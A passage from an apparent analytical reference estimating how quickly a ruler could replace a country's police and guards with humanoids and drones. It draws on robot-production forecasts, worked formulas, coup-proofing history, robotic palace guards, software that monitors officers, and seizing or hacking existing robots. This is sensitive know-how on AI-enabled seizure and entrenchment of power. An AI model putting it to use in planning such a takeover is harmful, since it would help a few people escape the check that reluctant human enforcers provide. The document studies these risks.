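World drone output accelerated the least, even though Ukraine's output grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2023 and 2026. The world figure is lower because Ukraine's new drones were at first a small addition to a large total.

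Suppose the world makes 10 million drones a year and output is growing by 11% a year. If Ukraine then raised its output from 800,000 to 2.2 million in a year, it would nearly triple its own production but add only 1.4 million drones, or 14% of the world total. World output would grow by about 25% that year instead of 11%.

A ruler could therefore expand drone production much faster than world production grows, as long as he can buy parts and his orders are small compared with the world's supply. He could not get humanoids quickly unless the whole industry grew, because one for each enforcer in the low case would mean 240,000 of them, almost four years of the world's current output.

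### Factories

New production lines take time to build, however much a buyer pays. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could be built in 6 to 9 months if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in those countries takes 6 to 10 months, but in China conversion saves little time.

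To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 110 million square feet of factories, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take 40,000 workers to build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate for running them may be too low. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people in its 70,000-square-foot RoboFab plant, and at that ratio the factories would need nearly 800,000 workers. Larger plants would probably need fewer people per robot.

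One country's needs are much smaller. A factory that made 240,000 humanoids a year would cover about 2.7 million square feet, half the size of one of those 20 plants. It would employ 1,000 to 3,000 people at the lower staffing levels, or 19,000 at RoboFab's staffing level.

A Western company can also speed up a line quickly once it has a building and suppliers. Figure reports that its BotQ plant went from making one Figure 03 humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At that pace, a plant running day and night would make 8,760 a year. But Figure had delivered just over 350 Figure 03s, about two weeks' output at the new rate, so it had yet to show that it could keep up that pace.

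### The shortage of reducers

Most robot parts are plentiful, but reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, are not. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers of several kinds. Denain and Rivière's typical design uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry weight, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The limit on humanoids follows directly:

- 3 million planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids
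- 2 million cycloidal reducers a year ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 humanoids

This is about eight times the current rate of production. The true limit is lower, because other industries also buy reducers and would not give them all up. If suppliers made enough reducers, the next parts to run short would be torque sensors, which measure the force on a joint, and high-resolution encoders, which measure its position. That would happen at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. A type of precision screw would run short at 1.5 million, and servo motors not until about 4.5 million.

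Suppliers can make more reducers fairly easily. They must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but they don't need the clean rooms that chips require, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

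More complex hands could use up much of that increase. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Robots that search and handcuff people may need such hands, though simple grippers could be enough for guarding a gate.

### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario in which demand rises suddenly and massively at the end of 2027. Companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed humanoid production before the end of 2030. The figures below are the yearly production rates the world might reach by then.

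| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible but harder | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The first range for humanoids hardly depends on the demand shock, because output that started at 200,000 a year and kept doubling every nine months would reach 3.2 million a year after three years without it. To reach 5 to 10 million in the same three years, output would have to double every six to eight months. A forecast based only on past demand shocks would be 10 to 30 million, so the limits on factories and reducers lower the forecast by more than half.

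The upper estimates for humanoids and quadrupeds also conflict, because both robots would draw on the same supply of planetary reducers. A quadruped needs four, so making 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds a year would take 120 million reducers, 40 times current annual output. Denain and Rivière consider at most a 30-fold increase plausible.

Drone production can grow sooner because drones don't need special factories or many precision parts. Propellers and perhaps chips would eventually run short, but manufacturers can expand propeller production much more easily than reducer production.

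### Converting the car industry

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reaches a far higher number by assuming that car plants switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If converted plants produced half that weight in humanoids, at about 80 kg each, they would make roughly a billion robots a year. Todd thinks this could happen within five years.

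Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. Building a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current annual output, and empty car plants would not supply them. When Ford began making aircraft engines at its Rouge plant in the Second World War, its existing tools covered only a tenth of what the work required. Car companies mostly supplied engines and parts, not finished planes. If humanoid production grew as fast as American warplane production did after 1939, it would rise from 64,000 a year to about 6.7 million in five years, which is still only about 1/150 of Todd's figure.

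Todd presents the estimate as an order of magnitude and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct it. If car plants can't be used, he calculates that production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, doubling every year. From today's higher rate, it would take about 14. A commenter on the article predicts 20 years, because a factory depends on several layers of suppliers and robot joints need much finer work than cars. The leading humanoid makers no longer build their robots by hand, contrary to the commenter's claim that such machines are still made that way.

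Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects an even faster conversion. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of a podcast interview, describes superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) converting car factories to make robots and creating a robot economy in months. The AI would control today's best robots from a data centre. It might start by coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones.

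The speed here comes almost entirely from the AI, which could redesign robots to use fewer scarce parts and plan thousands of conversions at once. But it would start with the same number of machine tools, and someone would still have to make the first few million reducers on them. Todd guesses that superintelligence would make the process 2 to 10 times faster, cutting a five-year conversion to 6 to 30 months.

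In Kokotajlo's more recent scenario, governments deliberately slow AI down, yet economic output still grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, the economy would double in a little over a year.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots could build more robots, because it would matter only once large numbers of capable ones were at work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make it the centre of their forecast in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

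Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise output before robots can replace manual workers. AI could watch people through cameras and microphones and tell them what to do next. They estimate that this would make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. They add another doubling from office workers who would move to manual jobs after AI replaced them. Together, these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold.

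Robots would then take over the manual work as well. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly they could double their own number:

- **From the value of factories.** Physical capital in American manufacturing is worth about twice what the sector produces in a year, so it could reproduce itself in about two years. Good AI management might cut this to a year or less.
- **From the value of a robot's work.** A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year pays for itself in five months. Building new factories for the extra robots raises this to between one and two years, and replacing human engineers with AI brings it back to about one.

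Both methods rely on a guess about how much AI would improve production. The second also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and their estimates of the doubling time range from about a year to "a few years". Even a few years would be faster than the last doubling in the number of robots in the world, which took six years. They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

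### An estimate from industrial statistics

The physicist Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses much better data. The US government records what about 400 industries buy from each other, along with the buildings and machines that each one owns. From these tables, Binder calculates how fast an economy without human workers could grow if it put all its output into making more of itself. With only one industry, the calculation would be:

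growth rate = (yearly output − materials used up − wear) ÷ capital

If $100 of capital yields $56 of new capital a year, and this is continuously reinvested, the economy grows at a rate of 0.56 a year and doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.2 years. For an economy with hundreds of industries, the method calculates the mix that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the article, gives the results under different assumptions.

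| Assumption | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories keep current hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Robots at $30,000, factories run day and night | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| The same, with costlier mining and energy and with construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
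| The same, with almost half of output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on how fast production could grow. A $30,000 humanoid that replaced a $30-an-hour worker day and night would pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy would still take about a year to double, because doubling it mostly means building more power stations, machine tools and steelworks.

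These rates apply to an economy that has already reorganised itself around heavy industry. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how long that reorganisation would take, starting from today's American economy. Allowing for construction delays, energy output would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. The number of robots would grow much sooner, passing 20 million in about year four if factories ran day and night. Breaking up existing buildings and machines for reuse would bring energy growth forward by a few months at most, so in this model converted factories help far less than Todd expects. However, the two estimates measure different things, and converted car plants could add more to robot production than to electricity supply.

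A ruler would not need to reorganise a whole economy. Binder's simplest model starts with a small automated sector that receives money from outside and reinvests everything it makes:

yearly increase in its capital = growth rate × its capital + outside investment

If outside investment equals 13% of national income, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years. If it equals 0.1%, this takes about 12 years. Investing 130 times less makes it take only about two and a half times as long, because most of the later growth comes from the sector itself. This assumes that, from the start, the sector can buy any machine or material it lacks.

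### Objections to rapid self-replication

Economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti doubt that automation leads to explosive growth. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they argue that "weak links" restrain growth. If production requires many tasks, the ones that machines do badly hold back all the others.

Binder replies that people freed from other work can do the tasks that machines can't. If machines can do 19 tasks out of 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This argument is strong where workers can switch jobs easily, but weaker for tasks that take years to learn. Weak links are also a bigger problem for the whole economy than for robot production, which doesn't depend on jobs such as singing or babysitting.

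Energy could also limit growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and an economy powered by solar panels, batteries or nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. These limits matter little for a police fleet, because even 1.6 million machines are far fewer than the tens of millions of robots Binder expects in the first few years.

The supply of magnets could limit production sooner. Strong permanent magnets for motors contain small amounts of dysprosium, a rare earth metal that comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes it as the tightest constraint among the rare earths. Miners could get more dysprosium by processing much more ore. Motors can also use other magnets, but the common substitute stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

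### The case for 10 to 20 years

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly robot production could grow. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid that matches human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. He does not think such a prototype exists yet.

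His main evidence is experience with simpler robots. Six years before the conversation, he tried a pavement delivery robot made by Starship and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits slowed its growth, and he notes that Waymo needs years to expand even though its technology works. Even if factories could make humanoids in large numbers, one whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be worthless to most businesses.

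Lee also stresses tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, it could take decades to restart the factories. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, replies that AI could train on these tasks or work them out by trial and error. She thinks that within 10 years, AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand its own infrastructure without any people. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Running without any people is a much harder goal than building a robot police force, because a ruler can keep some human workers to build and maintain the robots.

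Lee's forecast for robots is less pessimistic than it sounds, since 100 million is far more than any police force needs. If the number of robots doubled every year and reached 100 million in year 10, it would pass 1.6 million, the high requirement for the country of 80 million, in year 4. If it doubled every year and reached a billion in year 20, it would pass 1.6 million in about year 11. These are world totals, so one country would wait longer to get 1.6 million robots of its own.

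### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast | Who directs the work | Do robots build robots? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | people | no | 5–10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a shock |
| Todd | people, perhaps with AI | later on | a billion a year within five years if car plants convert |
| Kokotajlo | superintelligent AI | yes | a robot economy in months |
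| Forethought | AI | yes, after a stage of AI-directed human labour | robots double about once a year at first |
| Binder | AI | yes | tens of millions of robots in a few years |
| Lee | people | only in part | 100 million to a billion robots in 10–20 years |

The biggest gap between the forecasts, months versus years, comes from their assumptions about who directs the work. Kokotajlo assumes that superintelligence can overcome shortages of parts and skills almost as soon as they appear, while Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers who must wait for suppliers to expand. Nobody has seen an AI run an industrial mobilisation, so past wars provide evidence only about the forecast that assumes ordinary managers.

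Robots that build robots explain less of the difference between forecasts in the first few years, because the first million robots will come mostly from factories that people run. This effect separates the forecasts only later, when the totals reach hundreds of millions of robots.

Lee gives mining and permits the most weight, and Binder gives them the least. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost hardly change the growth rate. Delays slow growth more. If new structures took two years to become useful instead of no time, the growth rate with factories running day and night would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, and the doubling time would rise from 11 to 17 months. The model applies the same delay to every structure, even though a mine might take ten years to open and a warehouse one. Binder thinks regulation would move the work elsewhere, since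 a country that refused robots would soon fall behind one that allowed them.

The forecasts also depend on demand. Denain and Rivière's higher figures are possible only if robots can replace much of the world's manual labour, because investors would then pay for factories and reducers at any price. Todd expects such robots to eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, and predicts demand for about a billion a year. Lee expects that for a long time companies will prefer simpler machines with a person working beside them. If he is right, humanoid production could level off long before the supply of reducers limits it.

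A ruler's order would not create a shock on this scale. An order for 240,000 humanoids, worth about $7 billion, could keep several new factories busy but would be too small to transform the world's parts industry. A great power that replaced its whole army could have a larger effect.

### Production after a seizure of power

The forecasts assume functioning trade and willing workers, but a ruler who had just seized power might have neither. How much this slowed him would depend first on whether he could still import.

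If the ruler could buy robots on the world market, Denain and Rivière's world forecast would be the best guide. A country of 80 million has about 1% of the world's people, and a proportionate share of the clearly achievable output in 2030 would be 15,000 to 30,000 humanoids and 1 to 2 million drones a year. He could outbid other buyers for more, but robots good enough to make arrests would also be good enough for factories and warehouses everywhere. Binder expects the early boom to raise the prices of physical goods as investors compete for machinery. The ruler would face less competition if he bought before the boom, but the robots would be much less capable.

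If other countries stopped selling him robots and parts, he would have to build an industry first. The four years America took to build a synthetic rubber industry are a more realistic precedent than the growth of its aircraft industry, which began with strong car makers and suppliers. Binder's yearly doubling would be a poor guide because it describes countries that already have a full range of industries, although the method does assume no foreign trade. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation for 18 rich countries, Germany, with about 84 million people, has the longest doubling time, at 1.8 years. A poorer country without makers of chips, bearings or reducers would have to create those industries before their output could double.

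Production constraints would slow the growth of drone output less than that of humanoid robots. Ukraine expanded drone production quickly during wartime, but it had foreign money, Chinese parts and volunteers. An isolated ruler might have none of these.

Reluctant workers would be a problem mainly at the robot factory's suppliers. A plant that made 240,000 humanoids a year might employ only a few thousand people, and the ruler could pay them well or bring in foreigners. The suppliers employ many more people, in many towns, and a strike at the only factory that makes a particular gear reducer would stop the assembly line. In World War II, American aircraft makers could recruit hundreds of thousands of inexperienced workers because most of the public supported the war.

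AI could help a ruler manage such workers. The cameras and microphones in Forethought's first stage would also show who was working slowly, and unskilled recruits with good instructions could replace some of the experts who left. But the tenfold gain depends on people following the instructions. Lee thinks a society in which AI tells human workers exactly what to do will be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. A regime could try to force them to obey, but that would take more enforcers while it was trying to manage with fewer.

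A dictator could ignore planning rules and local objections, which might bring the time a Western country needs to build a new factory closer to China's 6 to 9 months. He would still need experienced builders and imported equipment, and a coup could drive away the builders and cut off the imports.

Most of these problems would be smaller for a leader who built the factories before seizing power. An elected government can order robots for industry, border security or defence while trade is open and workers have no reason to refuse. If output doubled every year, starting two years earlier would quadruple the rate of production at the time of the coup.

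## A worked estimate of the time to replace a country's enforcers

The time needed to replace a country's enforcers depends on how many machines the work requires and how fast the ruler can get them. The calculation below estimates that time for the invented country of 80 million people, using the evidence on police numbers, production, field performance and industrial growth. It is this reference's own calculation, not a published forecast.

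The number of machines the ruler needs, N, is:

N = inhabitants × enforcers per inhabitant × share replaced × replacement ratio

If he replaces every enforcer and each machine does one person's work, N is 240,000 in the low case (3 enforcers per 1,000 people) and 1.6 million in the high case (20 per 1,000).

Let q be the yearly rate at which machines reach the regime at the start, and D the doubling time of that rate in years. If output grows smoothly and no machines break, the fleet after T years is:

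fleet = (q × D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. Setting the fleet equal to N and solving for T gives:

T = D × log2(1 + N × ln 2 ÷ (q × D))

The function log2 counts doublings, so log2(8) is 3. In the low case with q = 50,000 and D = 1, the number in brackets is 1 + 240,000 × 0.69 ÷ 50,000, or about 4.3. Getting from 1 to 4.3 takes 2.1 doublings, so the replacement takes 2.1 years.

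| Starting output per year, doubling yearly | 240,000 machines | 1.6 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.1 years | 7.8 years |
| 50,000 | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |

The higher starting output roughly equals China's entire humanoid production. Chen (2026), in *China's robot rush*, reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026. That figure is a total for the year, whereas q is a starting rate, so production that starts at 50,000 a year and doubles yearly delivers about 72,000 machines in its first twelve months.

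No country of 80 million could expect to buy all of China's humanoids. Even 5,000 a year would be more than half of what Chinese makers were selling abroad in early 2026. China's own government could take the whole supply, but it has far more enforcers to replace. The formula gives 4.8 years to replace its roughly 2 million uniformed police, not counting soldiers or the paramilitary police.

### Most of the machines arrive late

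When output doubles every year, about half of the fleet arrives in the last year. In the low case with a starting output of 5,000, the ruler has only 15% of his machines halfway through the 5.1 years. His police would therefore have years to notice the programme while they still greatly outnumbered the robots.

A ruler could shorten that warning by waiting. Suppose he orders nothing for two years while civilian demand quadruples the supply available to him from 5,000 to 20,000 machines a year. He would then need 3.2 years to get 240,000 and would finish only about six weeks later than if he had started at once. His robots would also be newer and more capable.

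Waiting makes sense especially now, because humanoids can do so little police work. In November 2026, Morgan Stanley expected the first commercial deployments, in selected tasks, in 2027, but did not expect widespread adoption soon, according to Webindia123's *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* (2026). The years in the table start when robots can do the job, and nobody knows when that will be.

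### Losses

Robots also break and wear out. If g is ln 2 ÷ D and λ is the yearly loss rate, the fleet after T years becomes:

fleet = q × (e^(gT) − e^(−λT)) ÷ (g + λ)

With a starting output of 50,000 that doubles every year, losing 20% of the fleet a year lengthens the low case from 2.1 years to 2.3, and losing 50% lengthens it to 2.6. Losses have little effect because most of the machines are new.

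Losses matter much more if output stops growing. At a steady 50,000 machines a year, the ruler would have 240,000 after 4.8 years without losses. If he lost 20% of the fleet each year, it would take him 16 years. The fleet would then level off at 250,000, as the hospital's robots did at 160, so he could never reach the high case.

Losses also continue after the replacement is complete. A fleet of 240,000 that loses a fifth of its machines each year needs 48,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. If a foreign supplier stopped deliveries, the fleet would shrink by half in about three years.

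### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the low case with a starting output of 5,000 and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Years to replace all enforcers, unless stated |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.1 |
| 20 enforcers per 1,000 people instead of 3 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 machines per enforcer | 2.9 |
| 3 machines per enforcer | 6.7 |
| Only a quarter of enforcers replaced | 3.2 |
| Starting output of 500 | 8.4 |
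| Starting output of 50,000 | 2.1 |
| Output doubles every six months | 3.0 |
| Output doubles every two years | 8.3 |
| Output doubles every four years | 12.9 |
| Output does not grow | 48 |
| 20% of the fleet lost each year | 5.4 |
| 50% of the fleet lost each year | 5.8 |

The estimate depends most on the doubling time. A tenfold error in the starting output or the number of machines needed changes it by only about three doublings, or three years if output doubles yearly. If each doubling takes four years instead of one, the total rises by almost eight years. If output doesn't grow, the ruler would wait half a century.

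Yearly doubling is a fairly optimistic assumption for a long build-up. Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 446,000 humanoids in 2030, according to Chen, which implies a doubling time of about 15 months from 2026 on. At that pace, the low case takes 6.0 years instead of 5.1. But forecasters have been too cautious so far. The bank raised its 2026 forecast from 14,000 to 28,000 in January and to 50,000 in June. If a ruler could buy the whole supply, the combined increase would cut the low case from 3.7 years to 2.1.

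Parts suppliers are also expanding. The Chinese company Leaderdrive raised its capacity from 50,000 strain wave reducers a month in early 2026 to about 70,000 by June, according to Wallstreetcn's *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段* (2026). It planned to reach 100,000 to 120,000 a month by the end of the year. This fits capacity doubling in about a year, at least for now.

At a starting output of 5,000, the ruler would be receiving 1.1 million robots a year by the end of the high case, more than twice as many as the world's current supply of reducers could support. By the end of the low case he would be receiving 171,000 a year, about a third of that limit. The 7.8-year estimate therefore depends on a large expansion of the parts industry, while the 5.1-year estimate might not.

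The dispute over how many humanoids China makes matters less. Doubling the lowest and highest counts for the first half of 2026 gives starting outputs of about 38,000 and 80,000 a year. The low case takes 2.4 years at the lower starting output and 1.6 years at the higher one.

Counting only full-size robots makes a bigger difference. Morgan Stanley expects them to make up only 30% of China's 2026 shipments, or about 15,000. Starting from that number, the low case takes 3.6 years. The bank expects the full-size share to reach 70% by 2028, so full-size shipments should grow faster than the total, and the true time would be somewhat shorter.

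The replacement ratio is the hardest input to estimate. Small Wars Journal's *Our New Model Robot Armies* quotes Major General Mick Ryan's suggestion that by 2030 a battlegroup of 1,200 soldiers might become 250 to 300 soldiers with "several thousand robotic systems". If that means 3,000 robots, about three would replace each soldier. But many of Ryan's robots would be small and do a single job, and he was describing combat, not policing.

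Combining several favorable or unfavorable assumptions gives estimates from 1.1 to about 15 years. The low case assumes 0.4 machines per enforcer, a starting output of 50,000 machines a year and output that doubles every nine months. The high case assumes a starting output of 5,000 machines a year, output that doubles every two years and the loss of a fifth of the fleet each year.

### Delays before and after delivery

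If a ruler has to build his own factories, construction adds about 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. He can avoid this delay by buying from existing factories.

Procurement can be slow even when a government is in a hurry. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds (Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Officials blamed cumbersome contracts and purchasing decisions by committees. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, moved much faster on a simpler project. It won a contract for an attack drone called LUCAS in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat within a year.

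Testing times vary even more. The US Navy's unmanned Fire Scout helicopter first flew about a year after the Navy ordered it, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, six years after that flight. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system and now takes as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a system fails, his side stops using it. A ruler could treat cheap camera drones the same way, but he would be reckless to put barely tested armed robots in his own palace.

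The machines then need trained operators. Operators of the US Army's larger drones train for at least a year. The Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

Because so many machines arrive in the last year, the ruler would also have to train about half of his support staff and install about half of his charging points in that year. In the low case with a starting output of 5,000, he would receive about 124,000 machines in the final year. At Waymo's ratio of 0.4 support staff per machine, those machines would need about 50,000 new workers. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, so a country can train people on this scale, though Ukraine was fighting for its survival and flying drones is a different job from supporting these machines.

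Commanders may also leave new machines unused. In 2024, the captain of an American warship under attack by Yemen's Houthi militants put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Police commanders would have another reason to hesitate, because the robots would be meant to replace them. AgiBot, which has built more humanoids than any other company, told Global Times that delivery networks and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" from building a prototype.

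Some of this work can happen while the factories are being built or the early machines are arriving. If a ruler needs nine months to build factories and six months to put the last machines into service, the total rises from 5.1 years to about 6.3. If the factories take two years and that last step takes a year, the total is about 8 years.

### Replacing only some enforcers

The ruler may not need to replace every enforcer, though the calculation so far has assumed that he must. Popular Science's *Robots May Replace One-Fourth Of U.S. Combat Soldiers By 2030, Says General* reports that General Robert Cone once considered cutting American brigades from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 and using robots to make up the lost firepower. A ruler could also start by replacing the people best placed to overthrow him.

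Rulers have long protected themselves with a separate force. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* examines how the regimes of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria created parallel militaries and relied on special loyalties to guard against coups. A robotic guard would serve the same purpose without depending on family or tribal ties. Forethought warns that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build one and later use it in a coup.

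Suppose the capital of the invented country has 8 million people, a tenth of the population. The table shows how long it would take to replace only the ruler's guard or only the capital's enforcers, assuming one machine per enforcer, yearly doubling and no losses.

| What the ruler automates | Machines | Starting output of 500 | Starting output of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard force | 5,000 | 3.0 years | 0.8 years |
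| The capital, at 3 enforcers per 1,000 people | 24,000 | 5.1 years | 2.1 years |
| The capital, at 20 per 1,000 | 160,000 | 7.8 years | 4.5 years |
| The whole country, at 3 per 1,000 | 240,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

Automating the capital at ordinary police density takes three years less than automating the whole country. If production starts at 5,000 machines a year, 20% of machines are lost each year, and the last ones take six months to put into service, automating the capital would take about 2.8 years. The 24,000 machines would cost about $2.6 billion at UBTECH's 2025 price of about $110,000 per full-size robot.

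A guard force would be easier still, especially if it mainly had to watch entrances and shoot intruders. Quadrupeds and drones can already do part of that job. Wallstreetcn reports that China's state electricity company, State Grid, has placed a single order that includes 5,000 quadrupeds. A government could therefore buy enough machines for such a guard within months, though it would still need reliable software and probably people to authorise each shot.

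A guard of 5,000 robots would save no labour if each robot on duty needed its own operator. At 50% availability, about 2,500 robots would be working at any time, and controlling them around the clock would take 12,500 people. If one operator could handle ten robots, 1,250 operators would be enough.

Those operators might also be easier to control than soldiers. In a comment on Roff's 2016 post at Duck of Minerva, a reader pointed out that remote operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, with digital records of everything they did and a few armed loyalists to manage them. They could still refuse to fire, but they could not attack the ruler as easily as a palace guard could.

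The ruler could also keep all his police and use machines to watch them. Fitting each of the 240,000 enforcers with a camera would take about 18 minutes of the world's camera production. Software could then flag officers who skipped patrols, met in private or ignored an order to fire. This would make it riskier to be the first to refuse. Monitoring would help much less if a whole unit refused at once, as happened in Madagascar, because the ruler would know about the mutiny but still need someone to stop it. A robotic guard could do that, so the two measures are more useful together than separately.

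### Taking over machines already in the country

A ruler might not have to buy the machines. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army* argues that commercial and military robots increasingly differ only in their software and what they carry. If so, a country with many robots in warehouses and on building sites already has much of the hardware for a robotic police force.

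Today that stock is far too small. AgiBot had built only 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, and seizing every one of them worldwide would provide a twelfth of the 240,000. Seizing machines also shortens the time by less than their share of the total. If the ruler seizes S usable machines at the start, he has to acquire only N − S more. With 100,000 seized machines and a starting output of 5,000, the low case falls from 5.1 years to 4.4, because a growing industry would have delivered the last 100,000 in about nine months anyway.

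Once the civilian stock exceeds the number of robots needed, the time to replace the enforcers no longer depends on how fast factories can build them. If the invented country had one capable humanoid for every hundred people, it would have 800,000, more than three times the low requirement. The replacement could then take only as long as it takes to change the software, add weapons or restraints, and move the robots into position.

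He might gain control of them in several ways. For a state company's robots, a government order may be enough. For private ones, he could force the manufacturer to send out an update. Forethought also describes a coup in which someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else takes over autonomous military systems, disabling some and using the rest. This would be easier if most of the systems shared the same software and therefore the same weaknesses. After the takeover, a rival or a foreign power could use those weaknesses against the new ruler.

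Seizing working robots also stops the work they were doing. State Grid's quadrupeds may be suitable for guard duty, but a ruler who took such robots from electricity networks that had come to rely on them could endanger the power supply his machines need. A country in which robots move most of the food and parcels would have the most machines to seize, but seizing them would also cause the most disruption. A ruler could limit the damage by taking a small share from each industry or by using the robots for only a few days during a crisis.

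### Territory outside the robotic core

In the low case, machines would replace only the capital's 24,000 enforcers. The other 216,000 would still be people, and they would police 72 million inhabitants. They could refuse to collect taxes, let protesters block the roads into the capital or join a revolt.

At 20 machines per 1,000 people, the ruler's 24,000 machines could cover an area with at most 1.2 million inhabitants, even if none stayed behind to protect the capital. They could put down local revolts in the provinces one at a time, but would be too few to handle several at once.

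Regimes can still survive for a long time when only the core of the country is secure. Powell (2017) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst's observation that African regimes often settle into an equilibrium with a stable capital and a chaotic countryside. A ruler who mainly wants to stay in power might accept that.

Syria's civil war shows how long such a core can last and what it depends on. President Bashar al-Assad relied on a handful of politically reliable units, according to the Middle East Institute, and his army kept the territory most vital to the regime despite tens of thousands of defections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). But it failed to retake Aleppo in mid-2014 and lost Idlib, a provincial capital, in March 2015. In another analysis, Carnegie judged that the regime might be unable to defend areas outside its core territory, but that Hezbollah, Iran's Revolutionary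 Guards and Shia militias would fight hard to hold that territory.

Assad fell in December 2024. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* names the near-complete absence of his foreign backers as one of the most important changes since 2020, when his lines had held despite heavy losses. A robotic core could depend just as heavily on outsiders if its spare parts and software came from abroad. Unlike Assad's reliable units, though, the machines would not desert when the regime looked likely to lose.

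Favouring a special force can also provoke the soldiers left out of it. In Mali, the soldiers who overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré accused him of denying the army adequate resources, an accusation he rejected. Powell notes that the coup began spontaneously while Touré was trying to quell a mutiny at an army base. A ruler who spent billions on robots for the capital while his provincial troops lacked resources would give them a similar grievance.

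But provincial police might obey a ruler whose capital looked impossible to take, just as officers in past coups often joined the likely winner. The ruler would then keep control of much of the country without replacing its police, as long as the police believed that he would win and that enough of their colleagues would obey.

He could also treat the capital as a first stage and keep building. If output started at 5,000 and doubled every year, the other 216,000 machines would take about three more years after the capital's force was complete. For the first two of those years, human enforcers would still outnumber machines nationwide.
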